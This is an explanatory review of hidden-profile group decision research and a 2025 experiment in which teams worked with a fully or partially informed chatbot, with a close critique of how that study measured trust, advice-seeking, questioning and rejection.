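# Why teams ask, question and reject an AI teammate's advice more: the evidence and the social information processing explanation

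## Teams with divided knowledge and the meanings of "asymmetry"

Organisations often give important decisions to groups because the members know different things. A hiring committee or a medical team can in principle pool its knowledge and choose better than any one member could alone. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s and found that groups usually fail to pool what they know. More recently, researchers have added AI systems to such groups. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) reported that teams asked a chatbot for advice more, questioned it more and rejected its recommendation more often when it had only some of the relevant facts than when it had all of them. They suggested that this could be explained by social information processing theory, which dates from 1978 and holds that people at work form attitudes partly from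 what others say and do. Their experiment used a laboratory task called the hidden profile.

### The hidden profile task

A hidden profile is a group decision task in which members can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985. The experimenter gives some facts to every member (shared information) and others to only one member (unshared information). The shared facts favour an inferior option, and the unshared facts favour the best one.

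Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to book a hall for a conference, either the Mill or the Harbour. Five equally important facts are relevant to the choice.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill costs less | Mill | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| The Mill is nearer the station | Mill | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| The Harbour has step-free access | Harbour | Ana |
| The Harbour has better acoustics | Harbour | Ben |
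| The Harbour allows free cancellation | Harbour | Chloe |

Ana counts two points for the Mill and one for the Harbour, so she arrives preferring the Mill. Ben and Chloe get the same count, so they prefer it too. Researchers call this a pre-discussion preference, meaning the option a member favours before the group talks. Nobody has reasoned badly, but the team would vote three to nothing for the Mill, even though the five facts together favour the Harbour by three to two.

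If all three had known the Harbour's advantages from the start, each would have preferred it, and a quick vote would have picked it. Psychologists call that arrangement a manifest profile and usually compare hidden profiles with it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, asked three-person groups to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. All five groups whose members had read every fact chose correctly, but only one of the 15 groups working on a hidden profile did. The candidates were the same, so the difficulty came from dividing the facts. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, a review by Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), reports that success rates for groups without help mostly fall between 0 and 30 per cent, for experienced practitioners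 as well as students.

### The information asymmetries model

Brodbeck and colleagues combined the existing explanations into the information asymmetries model. They argue that a group can outperform both its individual members and a simple vote among them when the facts form a hidden profile and the group handles those facts evenly. If the facts form a manifest profile, discussion cannot improve on the vote. If the group handles a hidden profile unevenly, it tends to reach the same decision as the vote would have. The model describes three ways that groups mishandle the facts.

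Groups bargain over preferences. Ana says she likes the Mill, the other two agree, and they book it before anyone has mentioned acoustics. Brodbeck and colleagues call this a negotiation focus and point out that it doesn't harm the decision as long as the members' preferences happen to be right. Time pressure encourages it. When Gigone and Hastie asked groups to make a long series of similar decisions, on average 36 in 56 minutes, the members combined their opinions and attended to little else. Early agreement, as in Ana's group, also encourages it.

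Groups also repeat what everyone already knows, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member independently mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, an unshared fact comes up with probability *p*, while a fact shared by three people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. With *p* at 0.3, these are 30 per cent and about 66 per cent, and all three of the Harbour's advantages come up less than 3 per cent of the time. Members also return to a shared fact more often once somebody has mentioned it. A longer discussion helps because members run out of new shared facts to mention, so the next new fact is more likely to be unshared. A group that votes early stops before this happens. Brodbeck and colleagues describe a separate bias towards mentioning facts that support what the speaker already favours.

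The remaining failure is that members may doubt a fact only one of them knows. When Ben says that the Mill costs less, Ana and Chloe can both confirm it. When he says that the Harbour has better acoustics, they have to take his word for it. Social validation means treating a fact as more credible because another member can confirm it. This puts unshared facts at a disadvantage unless they come with proof, such as an acoustics report. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Mojzisch and others in which people rated facts more highly when other members could corroborate them, whether they had known those facts beforehand or first heard them in the discussion. That result distinguishes social validation from the tendency to rate one's own information above other people's.

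Zercher and colleagues treat social validation as the model's individual-level failure. The original category also covers people's tendency to stick with their own first preference, which can lead them to the wrong choice even when they work alone. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, found that people hardly ever solved hidden profiles even after reading a discussion that included every fact. Faulmüller and colleagues then removed the discussion. They gave individuals one list of facts, asked for a preference, and then gave them the two remaining lists. Only 4 of 16 people chose the right candidate. When other participants received the same three lists together and made no early choice, 78 per cent chose correctly.

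Faulmüller and colleagues ran another experiment to compare the effects of social validation and preference. Participants read a transcript in which two fictitious colleagues confirmed facts favouring one poor candidate, while the participant's own starting facts favoured a different poor candidate. In that condition 58 per cent stuck to their first choice, the same share as when the colleagues' confirmations supported it. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of confirmation, but it shows that people stick to a first choice even when nobody backs it up. A team may therefore reject good advice just because it contradicts what the members already think, whatever their opinion of the adviser.

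### When an AI system counts as a team member

Zercher and colleagues borrow Seeber and others' definition of an AI team member as a system that draws inferences, tests assumptions, debates whether propositions hold and proposes solutions. Zercher and colleagues add that people may see the same generative AI as a tool in one setting and a team member in another, depending on its role and on how far the humans' work and the system's output depend on each other. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews only studies in which people worked directly with a relatively autonomous system towards a shared goal, and excludes those in which people merely used software with AI in it.

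Such rules are hard to apply. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified 54 experiments that their authors had described as human-AI teaming. In the largest cluster, 18 experiments, one AI system made a suggestion and one person made the decision, often on a task the person could have done alone. Hughes and Habli found it difficult to say what made the AI in these experiments more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the 54 experiments (46 per cent) would no longer qualify if a teammate had to have distinct capabilities and people had to perceive it as a teammate. They also doubt that definitions taken from human teams suit machines, since a loose enough reading of "interdependence" could include a person using a calculator.

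Others object to the word "teammate" itself. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertools". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he argues that calling machines teammates blurs who is responsible for an outcome and leads designers to imitate human sociality. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023) raises a similar objection to "collaboration" and "co-workers". In a discussion in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, a contributor quotes an article that takes the opposite view. It compares machine teammates to animals, suggesting that a machine can belong to a team, much as a working dog can, without being human-like or in charge.

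For experiments, the most workable way to distinguish an AI team member from a tool is by how someone presents it to the group. An AI team member is a system presented as a participant in the group's joint task, and a tool is a system that the group operates. Experimenters can control how they introduce a chatbot, but they have to measure whether the group accepts that introduction.

Facilitators fall between the two. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) distinguish intervening in a group's process, such as by drawing out quiet members, from intervening in content, such as by recommending an option. They gave some of their 281 groups a facilitator based on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and told it nothing about the options. Members shared more information, but the groups' decisions did not improve significantly. In *LLM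 Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) also kept the relevant facts from their facilitator, but 56.5 per cent of groups with a facilitator agreed on the right candidate, against 32.6 per cent of groups without one.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Alsobay and colleagues used groups of five and a facilitator that posted every 90 seconds. Córdova and colleagues used groups of three and a newer model. It stepped in only when it scored an intervention as likely to help, and it argued for an alternative when members agreed too quickly. The system did not have the correct answer in either experiment, so the groups never had an informed recommendation from it to accept or reject. Both experiments tested how groups handle facts, not how they treat an AI member that brings its own facts and advice.

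### Three senses of "asymmetry"

Writers on this subject use "asymmetry" to mean at least three things. The first is that some team members know facts that others do not before discussion begins. The second is that a group gives some facts more attention or credence than their content warrants. The third, source asymmetry, is that people treat the same advice differently depending on whether it comes from an AI or a human.

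Brodbeck and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They call a distribution of facts asymmetric when the members' separate sets of facts point to a different option from the full set. If three people each knew something different in favour of the Harbour and nothing in favour of the Mill, their definition would make this distribution symmetric. Zercher and colleagues use "asymmetric knowledge" to describe a chatbot that holds one member's share of the facts in a hidden profile.

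Any of the three can occur alone. In an example of unequal distribution alone, a chatbot replaces Chloe and holds her three facts. Ana, Ben and the chatbot each list what they have, Ana writes all five facts on a board, and the humans give each fact the same weight. They choose the Harbour. The facts were unequally divided, but the team handled them evenly and treated the chatbot's contribution as it would have treated Chloe's. In the model, this is the ideal case, in which discussion is worth the time a group spends on it.

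Unbalanced handling can also occur by itself. In this version, Chloe is back on the team and everyone has all five facts. Ana opens by announcing that she wants the Mill. Ben and Chloe would rather not argue, so they talk about the price and the station and then vote with her. The group does not discuss the other three facts, even though every member knows them and no machine takes part.

Source asymmetry needs a slightly different case, one in which the facts do not settle the question. Suppose the Mill has a third advantage, so that each hall has three points in its favour, and every member of a committee knows all six. The committee weighs them fairly and finds a tie. It then receives a one-line recommendation to book the Harbour. Many committees do this, and half are told that the recommendation came from a colleague in another office, while the other half are told that it came from a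 chatbot. If the committees that were told it came from a colleague follow it more often, the difference is source asymmetry, because only the stated source varied.

Zercher and colleagues use the phrase "AI-specific asymmetries" for how teams engage with a chatbot, what they do with its information and how much they trust it. These are different from source asymmetry, though the two are easy to confuse. The study compared teams whose chatbot held every fact with teams whose chatbot held one member's share, so the adviser was always an AI. A difference between these teams can show that people respond to what an AI knows. Testing whether they would respond differently to a person requires a human adviser with the same facts and the same recommendation.

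## The 2025 experiment with a chatbot as team member

Zercher and colleagues recruited 223 German-speaking students for a laboratory session of about an hour. They lost eight participants because of technical errors in the chatbot, which left 215 people in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a job flying long-distance routes. Each participant received €12, plus a small bonus if their team chose correctly.

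### The pilot task

The researchers wrote ten facts about each candidate, 40 in all. Some were good ("Is stress resistant") and some were bad ("Is considered arrogant"). They pretested the facts to make sure they were about equally strong, on average, across candidates. The correct choice was Gamma, who had the best balance of good and bad facts, with seven good and three bad. Alpha, Beta and Delta each had four good and six bad.

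Sixteen of the facts were shared and 24 were unshared. Every member knew all the good facts about Alpha, Beta and Delta and all the bad facts about Gamma, but only one of Gamma's good facts. The researchers split the 24 unshared facts among three profiles, X, Y and Z, so each profile contained eight facts that the other two lacked. The table shows how the candidates look to somebody who counts good and bad facts.

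| Candidate | One profile | Two profiles combined | All three profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta (each) | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

A member who gives every fact equal weight will rank Gamma last. But about 23 per cent of participants preferred Gamma before the discussion, presumably because they gave some facts more weight than others. Zercher and colleagues call this a weak hidden profile and chose it so that preferences would vary before the discussion.

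Participants had ten minutes to memorise their profile. In a recall test, they then listed an average of two to three of the six facts they had read about each candidate. They also named the candidate they preferred. The experimenters told them that one candidate was best and that each person knew some things the others did not. The team then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes while being filmed.

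### The three conditions and the chatbot

The 25 control teams had three human members, one for each profile. Another 28 teams had three humans with the same profiles and a full-knowledge AI, a chatbot called Alex that held all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. The last 28 teams had two humans, with profiles X and Y, and a partial-knowledge version of Alex that held profile Z. *Team-A collaboration*, a conference abstract by Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues about the same experiment, describes this as replacing one team member with a partially informed AI system. On profile Z alone, Alpha, Beta and Delta tie for first place, and Alex recommended one of them.

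Alex ran on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it hidden instructions containing the candidate facts, the rule of comparing good facts with bad ones, and a statement that all facts mattered equally. They set its "temperature", which controls how much a model's replies vary, close to zero to make its answers predictable. Teams typed to Alex in a browser window on a laptop. Alex greeted them and offered help, then replied to what they typed.

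The experimenters introduced Alex as "part of the team" and said that it had information relevant to the decision, but did not say how much. Teams could give Alex facts from their own profiles, which it could use in later answers. The experimenters therefore controlled the information Alex had at the start of a discussion, but not what teams added later.

The partial-knowledge AI differed from the AI in the other condition in several ways, any of which could have changed how a team treated it. It had fewer facts, recommended the wrong candidate, held eight facts that no human on the team could confirm, and worked with two people instead of three. The two humans could still have chosen correctly without Alex. If they had pooled their own profiles and counted the facts, Gamma would have come out ahead, with five good facts and three bad ones, while the other candidates had four of each.

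Comparing the partial-knowledge teams with the control teams comes closer to swapping a person for a machine, because Alex had exactly the facts that a third human would have had. But Alex contributed only when someone typed a message, and it could repeat its whole profile on request, while the humans had to rely on memory. A difference between these teams therefore would not show that people distrust a source because it is an AI.

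### Decisions and pre-discussion preferences

The full-knowledge AI more than doubled the share of teams that chose correctly. The partial-knowledge AI made no visible difference.

| | Three humans | Three humans and full-knowledge AI | Two humans and partial-knowledge AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
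| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Average trust in Alex (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Random guessing would give 25 per cent correct, so neither the control teams nor the partial-knowledge teams did much better than chance. Zercher and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. With so few teams, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points worse with the partial-knowledge AI to 25 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

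The full-knowledge teams' high score is less impressive given that Alex had the answer. Any team that asked for its recommendation and followed it would have been right, yet nine of the 28 teams chose somebody else. Because copying the partial-knowledge AI would always have led to the wrong choice, the gap in accuracy between the two AI conditions depends heavily on what Alex recommended. It does not show that teams working with an AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

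Members' pre-discussion preferences strongly influenced the team's choice when Alex did not supply the answer. At least one member had preferred the eventual choice from the start in 92 per cent of control teams and 86 per cent of partial-knowledge teams. With the full-knowledge AI, ten of the 28 teams chose a different candidate from the one two members had both preferred at the start.

All eight partial-knowledge teams that chose Gamma included someone who had preferred it before the discussion. The published test statistics imply that 11 partial-knowledge teams had such an early supporter and 17 did not. They also imply that 6 of the 11 control teams with an early supporter chose Gamma, compared with 1 of the 14 without one. In the full-knowledge teams, Zercher and colleagues found no significant relationship between having an early supporter and choosing correctly.

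Discussion with the partial-knowledge AI never led a team to Gamma unless one of its two human members already leaned that way. This fits what Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found for individuals, who mostly kept to their first preference even after reading every fact. However, when Zercher and colleagues compared how closely decisions followed pre-discussion preferences, only the control teams and the full-knowledge teams differed significantly, and the two AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other.

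### Information exchange

Research assistants coded 70 recorded discussions, noting each time a member mentioned or repeated a fact. On average, control teams mentioned about nine of the 24 unshared facts, partial-knowledge teams about 14 and full-knowledge teams about 19.

The partial-knowledge teams also mentioned more shared facts, so the balance between shared and unshared facts did not improve. Zercher and colleagues measure this balance by dividing the percentage of shared facts mentioned by the sum of the percentages of shared and unshared facts mentioned. A score of 50 per cent means a team favoured neither. The full-knowledge teams scored 51 per cent, while the control teams and the partial-knowledge teams both scored 60 per cent. On a similar measure of repeated facts, the partial-knowledge teams were closer to the full-knowledge teams. They scored 58 per cent, the full-knowledge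 teams 57 per cent and the control teams 61 per cent.

Some of the increase came from the coding method. In both AI conditions, the member at the laptop read Alex's lists to the others, and the coders counted those facts as mentioned. If a partial-knowledge team read out all eight of Alex's unshared facts and mentioned the humans' own 16 at the control teams' rate, it would cover 59 per cent of the unshared facts. The observed figure was 58 per cent, so Alex may have added its own facts to the conversation without prompting the humans to share many more of theirs.

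The chatbot also helped because participants had forgotten much of what they read and could ask it for a complete list. In the facilitator experiment by Córdova and colleagues, members kept their information sheets throughout the discussion, so an AI that recites facts should be less useful there.

In each AI condition, 22 of the 28 teams got Alex to list all the facts it held. Among the full-knowledge teams, 18 of those 22 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that never saw the whole list. Among the partial-knowledge teams, 5 of the 22 and 3 of the other six chose Gamma, a difference well within chance. The teams decided for themselves what to ask, so the full-knowledge result may partly reflect a difference between more and less thorough teams. Still, the full-knowledge list contained enough to identify Gamma, while the list from profile Z pointed away from Gamma until the humans added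 their own facts.

The partial-knowledge teams discussed the eight unshared facts in Alex's profile more than the unshared facts in either human's profile, although the more cautious of two statistical tests confirmed the difference for only one of the humans. Alex also had to repeat its candidate information more often than in the full-knowledge condition, an average of 2.2 times compared with 1.4. Alsobay and colleagues found a similar gap between what teams discussed and what they chose with their facilitator.

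Zercher and colleagues also report that the partial-knowledge teams had the most intense discussions, scoring 0.78 on a combined count of mentions and repetitions, against 0.52 for full-knowledge teams and 0.38 for control teams. They say this score is adjusted for the number of humans in the team. If they divided by that number, the team totals were 1.56 in both AI conditions and 1.14 in the control condition. Each person in a partial-knowledge team would then have talked more about the candidates than each person in a full-knowledge team, but the team totals would have been the same. Team size affects other measures in the experiment in the same way.

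### Trust in Alex and its status as a team member

After the discussion, participants rated 11 statements about Alex's competence, integrity and benevolence, such as "The AI Alex was honest". Average trust was 3.47 out of 5 with the full-knowledge AI and 3.21 with the partial-knowledge AI (p = 0.007).

The lower score is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so it shows weaker trust, by about a quarter of a point, rather than the mistrust Zercher and colleagues describe. Their test also appears to treat the 140 people in the AI conditions as independent, although members of the same team used the same chatbot and took part in the same conversation. Ignoring this usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Participants also rated Alex after their team had decided, so low trust could be a result of arguing with its answers and rejecting them, as well as a cause.

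The experimenters introduced Alex as a team member, but participants mostly saw it as a tool. On five-point scales, they rated it 4.17 as a tool and 2.42 as a team member, and the two AI conditions did not differ. The low team-member rating is understandable, since Alex was a text box on a laptop that responded only when prompted.

Whether people see an AI as a teammate may matter. In *Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration*, Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl (2025) studied 85 people in 35 teams with a generative AI teammate. They looked at "decisional ownership", or how far a decision belongs to the humans or to the AI, and found that ownership by the AI improved team climate only when people saw the AI as a teammate. Few participants accepted Alex as a teammate, so the results with Alex may not generalise to AI team members.

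### The process models

Zercher and colleagues combined the statistics and recordings into three diagrams, one for each condition, showing how a typical team reached its decision.

In the control diagram, members bargain over their preferences and focus on facts they all share. The team chooses the wrong candidate unless it overcomes both habits or someone favoured Gamma from the start. In the full-knowledge diagram, Alex recommends Gamma, whom most members did not want. Each fact Alex gives is also in at least one human member's profile, so someone can confirm it. The team trusts Alex, works through its information and switches to Gamma.

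The partial-knowledge diagram starts with the eight facts that nobody can confirm. Without this social validation, the team trusts Alex less and becomes more critical. It seeks advice more, questions the answers more and rejects the recommendation more often, though this pattern has its own measurement problems. The team discusses Alex's facts at length but doesn't combine them properly with its own, and it returns to the preferences it had before the discussion.

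The experiment supports some links in this chain better than others. The researchers measured the beginning (what Alex knew) and the end (what the team chose), and they found lower trust in the partial-knowledge condition. They did not measure whether anyone tried and failed to confirm a particular fact. The evidence for that link is their observation, from the recordings, that teams were often more surprised by Alex's unshared facts than by a human's. They call the sequence of events a proposal and offer the diagrams as a basis for later tests, which could also examine social information processing as a possible explanation for the critical behaviour.

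Participants' poor memory is a problem for this explanation. Members could in principle confirm all of the full-knowledge AI's facts, but they could list fewer than half of the facts they had read, so many of Alex's facts may have gone unconfirmed in that condition too. People recognise facts more easily than they recall them, so the objection weakens the explanation without refuting it.

A simpler explanation is that the partial-knowledge AI gave bad advice. The humans' combined facts favoured Gamma, and a team that had pooled even some of them had reason to doubt a chatbot that recommended Beta. A fourth condition, in which three humans held all three profiles and Alex also held profile Z, could have separated the two explanations. Alex's recommendation would still have been wrong, but somebody could have confirmed every fact behind it. Trust as low as in the partial-knowledge teams would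 have supported the bad-advice explanation, and higher trust would have supported the social validation explanation.

Zercher and colleagues write in their results that missing validation might have led to closer scrutiny, but in their conclusion they attribute the low trust to it outright. *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary from the University of Mannheim, where two of the researchers work, goes further and states that "people only trust AI-generated information if they can verify it". Yet average trust in the partial-knowledge AI was above the midpoint of the scale, even though nobody on the team could verify its unshared facts.

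### Hypotheses and exploratory findings

Zercher and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how the humans would discuss the candidates. They expected teams with either version of Alex to bargain less over preferences and concentrate less on shared facts than human teams, with both effects stronger for the full-knowledge AI. They regard the results as supporting all four hypotheses, but the support is uneven. Partial-knowledge teams followed their early preferences almost as often as control teams, and their discussions favored shared facts just as much.

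The findings on how teams dealt with Alex are exploratory, because the researchers asked open research questions about these outcomes and made no predictions. The outcomes were whether teams trusted Alex, used its facts, and sought, questioned or rejected its advice, as well as how accurate their final decision was. The difference in accuracy is still convincing because it is large and the outcome is simple. The smaller differences need a new experiment designed to test them.

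The team registered its study publicly, but according to the article's appendix, the original research questions became hypotheses and research questions during revision of the paper. The four hypotheses therefore deserve less weight than predictions made before the team collected its data.

### What a 2023 chatbot can show

Researchers can no longer rerun the experiment with the same chatbot through OpenAI's service. OpenAI shut down the model version behind Alex on 13 September 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. A replication would need a different model, so any change in the results could come from the model as well as from the participants, who have had several more years to get used to chatbots.

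A newer system could also behave differently in a discussion. Alex responded only when someone typed to it, whereas the GPT-5 facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested checked the group's chat for new messages every ten seconds and could step in unasked. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people might be more likely to see an AI as a team member if it had a voice or a physical body, or if they were required to consult it at set points. Their results on trust and tool ratings may therefore apply mainly to text chatbots that respond only when prompted.

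A stronger model would not automatically fix the partial-knowledge condition. An AI that reasons perfectly from profile Z will still put Gamma last, because the facts in that profile favour the other options. It would have to recognise that the humans might have facts it lacked, and ask for them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this ability in 15 newer models on 65 hidden profile tasks, using groups made up entirely of AI agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 81 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided the facts among several agents and let them talk, accuracy was 30 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent, but some models with excellent individual scores did badly in groups. The agents could use a fact once another agent had disclosed it,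 but they tended to settle on an answer based on the shared facts before asking what else the others knew.

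## Advice-seeking, questioning and rejection: what was measured

Zercher and colleagues claim that teams treated the partial-knowledge AI more critically, based on three measures: how often members sought Alex's advice, how often they questioned its answers, and whether the team's final choice matched its recommendation. The researchers compared one chatbot with another on these measures, but did not count how often members of the control teams asked for, doubted or overruled each other's advice.

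### Coding the recordings

The counts of advice-seeking and questioning come from the filmed discussions, 25 with the full-knowledge AI and 22 with the partial-knowledge AI. One author and a research assistant watched the films and grouped the recurring ways teams used Alex into six categories. Agreement between two people coding separately was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is acceptable but lower than the 0.91 for coding candidate facts, probably because voiced doubt is harder to recognise than a statement that Beta is arrogant.

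One of the two then coded all the films. This person could tell a team's condition from whether two or three humans were at the table, so expectations could have influenced the coding of unclear cases.

Zercher and colleagues divided the counts by the number of humans in the team. The table gives their per-person averages and also per-team averages, which are theirs multiplied by the number of humans (three or two).

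| What members did | Per person, full-knowledge AI | Per person, partial-knowledge AI | Per team, full-knowledge AI | Per team, partial-knowledge AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed how much a fact matters | 1.00 | 1.02 | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| Sought advice | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| Questioned Alex | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| Asked for candidate facts | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Gave Alex facts | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
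| Asked for an explanation | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

### Advice-seeking

The coders recorded advice-seeking when someone wanted Alex to suggest a particular candidate. Their example, "I will ask the AI which candidate it would suggest", was addressed to teammates, not to Alex. Advice-seeking per person was nearly three times as common with the partial-knowledge AI (0.93 against 0.32, p = 0.009).

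Asking for a recommendation is weak evidence of scrutiny. A team might ask Alex twice because it doubts the answer and wants to see whether it changes, or it might ask because it trusts Alex and wants to be told what to do. Zercher and colleagues classify advice-seeking as a form of negotiation, alongside questioning and weighing facts. On that reading, members were asking for Alex's vote. A request for reasons, such as "Let us ask him why he suggested Gamma", would be a clearer sign of checking. Such requests were rare in both conditions, and slightly rarer per team with the partial-knowledge AI.

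The partial-knowledge teams might also have asked more often for ordinary reasons. Two people who disagree have no majority, so another opinion is more useful to them than to a team of three. Alex's facts also left three candidates tied, so its answer may have been less stable from one request to the next. A team that has just given Alex new facts also has good reason to ask again. The partial-knowledge teams gave it facts almost twice as often, though the averages do not show whether they did so before asking for advice.

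### Questioning

Questioning meant "Scrutinizing the AI's responses", for example "I'm not sure if this is correct." Members questioned the partial-knowledge AI an average of 0.90 times each and the full-knowledge AI 0.35 times, a 2.6-fold difference (p = 0.023).

This is the most direct evidence of scrutiny in the experiment, but the category combines doubts about facts with doubts about recommendations. A member might doubt Alex's description of Delta as moody because nobody at the table had read the same thing, or disagree with Alex's recommendation of Delta simply because Delta was a poor choice. Only doubts about facts would support the social validation explanation. Recoding the films with a separate category for each kind of doubt would show which was more common.

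### How team size affects the counts

If every team in both conditions sought Alex's advice exactly once, a team of three would score 0.33 per person and a partial-knowledge team of two would score 0.50. The partial-knowledge teams would appear to seek 50 per cent more advice, although all the teams had behaved identically. The significance test ranks teams by score, so it would place every team of two above every team of three.

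Without the division, the differences are smaller. Advice-seeking rises from 0.96 to 1.86 per team, or about 1.9-fold instead of nearly threefold. Questioning rises from 1.05 to 1.80, or 1.7-fold instead of 2.6-fold.

Whether to count per team or per person depends on the behaviour. One request for advice serves the whole team, and each team had one laptop, so it makes sense to count requests per team. Any member can voice a doubt, so there is more reason to count questioning per person, although once one member has voiced a doubt, the others may not need to repeat it.

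The choice between per-team and per-person scores also affects the p-values. Using the published averages and standard deviations, Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives p-values of about 0.06 for advice-seeking per team and 0.17 for questioning per team. The same test on the per-person scores gives about 0.009 and 0.03, close to the published values, so the change comes from the division and not from using a different test. Even the per-person results are borderline after allowing for the six categories in which a difference could have appeared. The simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.008, which neither result meets.

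The chat logs from all 56 teams that had a chatbot provide a message count that does not depend on a coder's judgement. The researchers did not divide this count by the number of humans. Teams sent the partial-knowledge AI an average of 11.32 messages and the full-knowledge AI 7.79, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.087). The count varied much more among the partial-knowledge teams (standard deviation 9.51 against 3.68), so a few very active teams may account for much of the higher average.

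Teams that send more messages also get more answers to doubt. Dividing questioning per team by messages per team gives about 13 doubts per 100 messages with the full-knowledge AI and 16 with the partial-knowledge AI. The comparison is rough because the researchers had films of only 47 of the 56 teams. It may also hide part of a real effect, since doubting the answers could lead a team to send more messages.

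The best evidence for a real change is the mix of behaviours, which doesn't depend on team size. Advice-seeking and questioning together made up 26 per cent of the behaviours coders counted in teams with the full-knowledge AI and 43 per cent in teams with the partial-knowledge AI. Weighing facts made up 40 per cent with the full-knowledge AI and 24 per cent with the partial-knowledge AI. So the partial-knowledge teams probably used Alex differently, but the published per-person figures exaggerate the difference.

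### Rejection

Zercher and colleagues measured rejection by recording whether the team's final choice differed from the candidate Alex had recommended, so they did not need to code speech. Five of the 24 full-knowledge teams (21 per cent) and 13 of the 22 partial-knowledge teams (59 per cent) rejected the recommendation (p = 0.008). Because each team made only one decision, this measure was not divided by the number of humans.

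Each condition had 28 teams, so some are missing from these figures. In the full-knowledge condition, 19 teams accepted the recommendation, and they were the only teams that chose Gamma, so the four missing teams must all have chosen someone else. If teams were missing at random, the chance of that would be below 1 per cent. The most likely explanation is that these four never obtained a recommendation, in which case the acceptance rates describe only the teams that did.

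A team can also agree with an adviser without following its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and warn that simple agreement rates cannot distinguish advice that influenced a decision from advice that happened to match it. A team that already wanted Beta when Alex recommended it would count as having accepted Alex's advice.

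The control teams, which had no chatbot, give a rough estimate of how often teams would match the AI's recommendation by coincidence. Of these teams, 28 per cent chose Gamma, so about 28 per cent of teams that ignored the full-knowledge AI would still have matched it. The other 72 per cent chose one of the three weaker candidates. If those choices were evenly spread, about 24 per cent of teams that ignored the partial-knowledge AI would have matched it. The actual rates were 79 per cent with the full-knowledge AI and 41 per cent with the partial-knowledge AI. Coincidence therefore explains little of the difference between the two conditions, and the full-knowledge AI probably changed many more decisions. Only 22 teams had the partial-knowledge AI, so it is unclear whether its recommendation changed any.

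The partial-knowledge AI always recommended a wrong candidate, so the 13 teams that rejected its recommendation were right to do so. Nine teams wrongly accepted it. The full-knowledge teams would have done worse if they had rejected Alex this often. A higher rejection rate can therefore be a sign of good judgement, and listing it among a team's failings without saying what the team rejected is misleading.

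But rejecting bad advice did not lead most teams to the right answer. Only eight of the 28 partial-knowledge teams chose Gamma, and all eight had an early supporter of Gamma. At least five of the 13 teams that rejected Alex's recommendation must therefore have chosen another wrong candidate.

The usual ways of scoring the use of advice don't describe this outcome well. Raees and Papangelis set out eight possible cases, based on whether a person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision were right or wrong. The older approach treats a wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. That makes sense when there are two options, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With four candidates, a team can reject the wrong advice and still choose another wrong candidate.

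A newer approach measures whether people abandon a wrong first decision when the AI is right and keep a right one when the AI is wrong. It does not score cases where both start out wrong. Every partial-knowledge team without an early supporter of Gamma was in this position, because neither the members' own preferences nor Alex's recommendation included the correct answer.

### Rejecting a recommendation and rejecting information

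The eight facts that only the partial-knowledge AI held all favoured Gamma, the correct candidate. Two were good points about Gamma and six were bad points about the other candidates. Alex recommended someone else because the shared facts in its profile outweighed these eight.

Subtracting bad facts from good ones, the two humans' combined profiles already put Gamma two points ahead. Adding Alex's eight facts would have raised the lead to six. The ideal response was therefore to reject Alex's recommendation but keep the information. In the conference example, a chatbot with Chloe's facts would recommend the Mill. Ana and Ben should overrule it but note that the Harbour allows free cancellation.

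Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a formal way to measure what an adviser adds. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how each piece of information relates to the truth and always makes the best use of it. Let *R*(*D*) be the average payoff this person could achieve after seeing only the decisions *D* that people actually made, and *R*(*D* ∪ *V*) the payoff after also seeing some extra information *V*. The value that the people left unused is then

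*R*(*D* ∪ *V*) − *R*(*D*).

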